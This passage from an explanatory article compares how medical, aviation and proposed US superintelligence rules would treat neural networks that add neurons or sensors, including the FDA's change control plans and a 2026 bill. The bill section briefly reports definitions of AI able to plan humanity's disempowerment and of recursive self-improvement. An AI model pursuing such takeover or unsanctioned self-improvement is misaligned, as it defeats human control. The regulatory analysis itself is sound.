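The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar principle for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Under the guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024 for devices that use AI, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, and the device must keep its intended use.

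The rules would apply to an insulin pump whose network reads a glucose sensor, but not to the foraging robot. The pump's manufacturer could plausibly win approval for a plan to add one neuron, test the larger network on stored patient data and release it only if it kept every dose within set limits. A plan that just allowed the network to rewire itself would be too vague to test. The guidance allows automatic updates, but each one has to pass the agreed protocol, which would be hard to do if the network added a neuron between two doses.

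The guidance gives new sources of the same kind of signal as a possible planned change, so a plan might cover another manufacturer's glucose sensor. A heart-rate sensor would be much harder to include because it would give the network a new kind of information. If it also let the pump treat a different condition, the pump's intended use would change and the plan would not cover it.

### Learning in aircraft

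Aviation regulators are more cautious about learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI safety roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It recommends proceeding incrementally, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of the same year covers models that developers have trained and frozen by the time of approval, but not learning in operation, so an applicant with a network like NASA's DCS would have no established method to follow.

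The applicant could still change the network between flights. In both systems, changes to an approved aircraft design also need approval, but the process is lighter for minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness. Adding a neuron on the ground would create a new software version, which the applicant would have to verify before flight. The change could count as minor in a cabin system, but hardly in a flight controller. A new sensor would also need wiring and power, and it could fail, so the applicant would have to show what the aircraft does when the sensor gives wrong readings. The European guidance does not cover a network that gains a neuron or a sensor in flight.

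### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

The US has no general federal law on self-changing networks, but a bill from September 2026 could affect them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and partly as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

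No evolved robot controller comes near either definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A network with 4,096 connections uses about 8,200 operations per cycle, so at ten cycles a second it would take almost four trillion years to reach that total.

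The scope of a third part of the bill is less certain. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article that opposes the bill, reports that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it. Stan adds that the official summary names a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

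If that ability is one of the six banned characteristics, how the bill treats a robot that gains a neuron could depend on what made the change:

- **Offspring and live mutation:** the network doesn't change its own functions, but a prosecutor could still argue that the evolution program automates AI development, since it designs networks without a person.
- **Self-triggered mutation:** the network does change its own functions, so a literal reading could cover even Plantec's agents with 64 neurons. A court might well reject that reading, because nobody has shown that such a small network could lead to superintelligence.

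A sensor makes little difference under this test unless the network connects it by itself. The European and medical rules take almost the opposite approach, focusing on whether the developer planned and tested the change and much less on what triggered it. Lawmakers could exempt small controllers by applying the 10²⁵ threshold to the banned characteristics as well, but that would also exempt a small program that directs a much larger model.

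According to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, only once and does not define it. Casar said in November that a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Its drafters would have to decide whether a network that adds a neuron to itself counts as improving itself, even if the change makes it perform worse.
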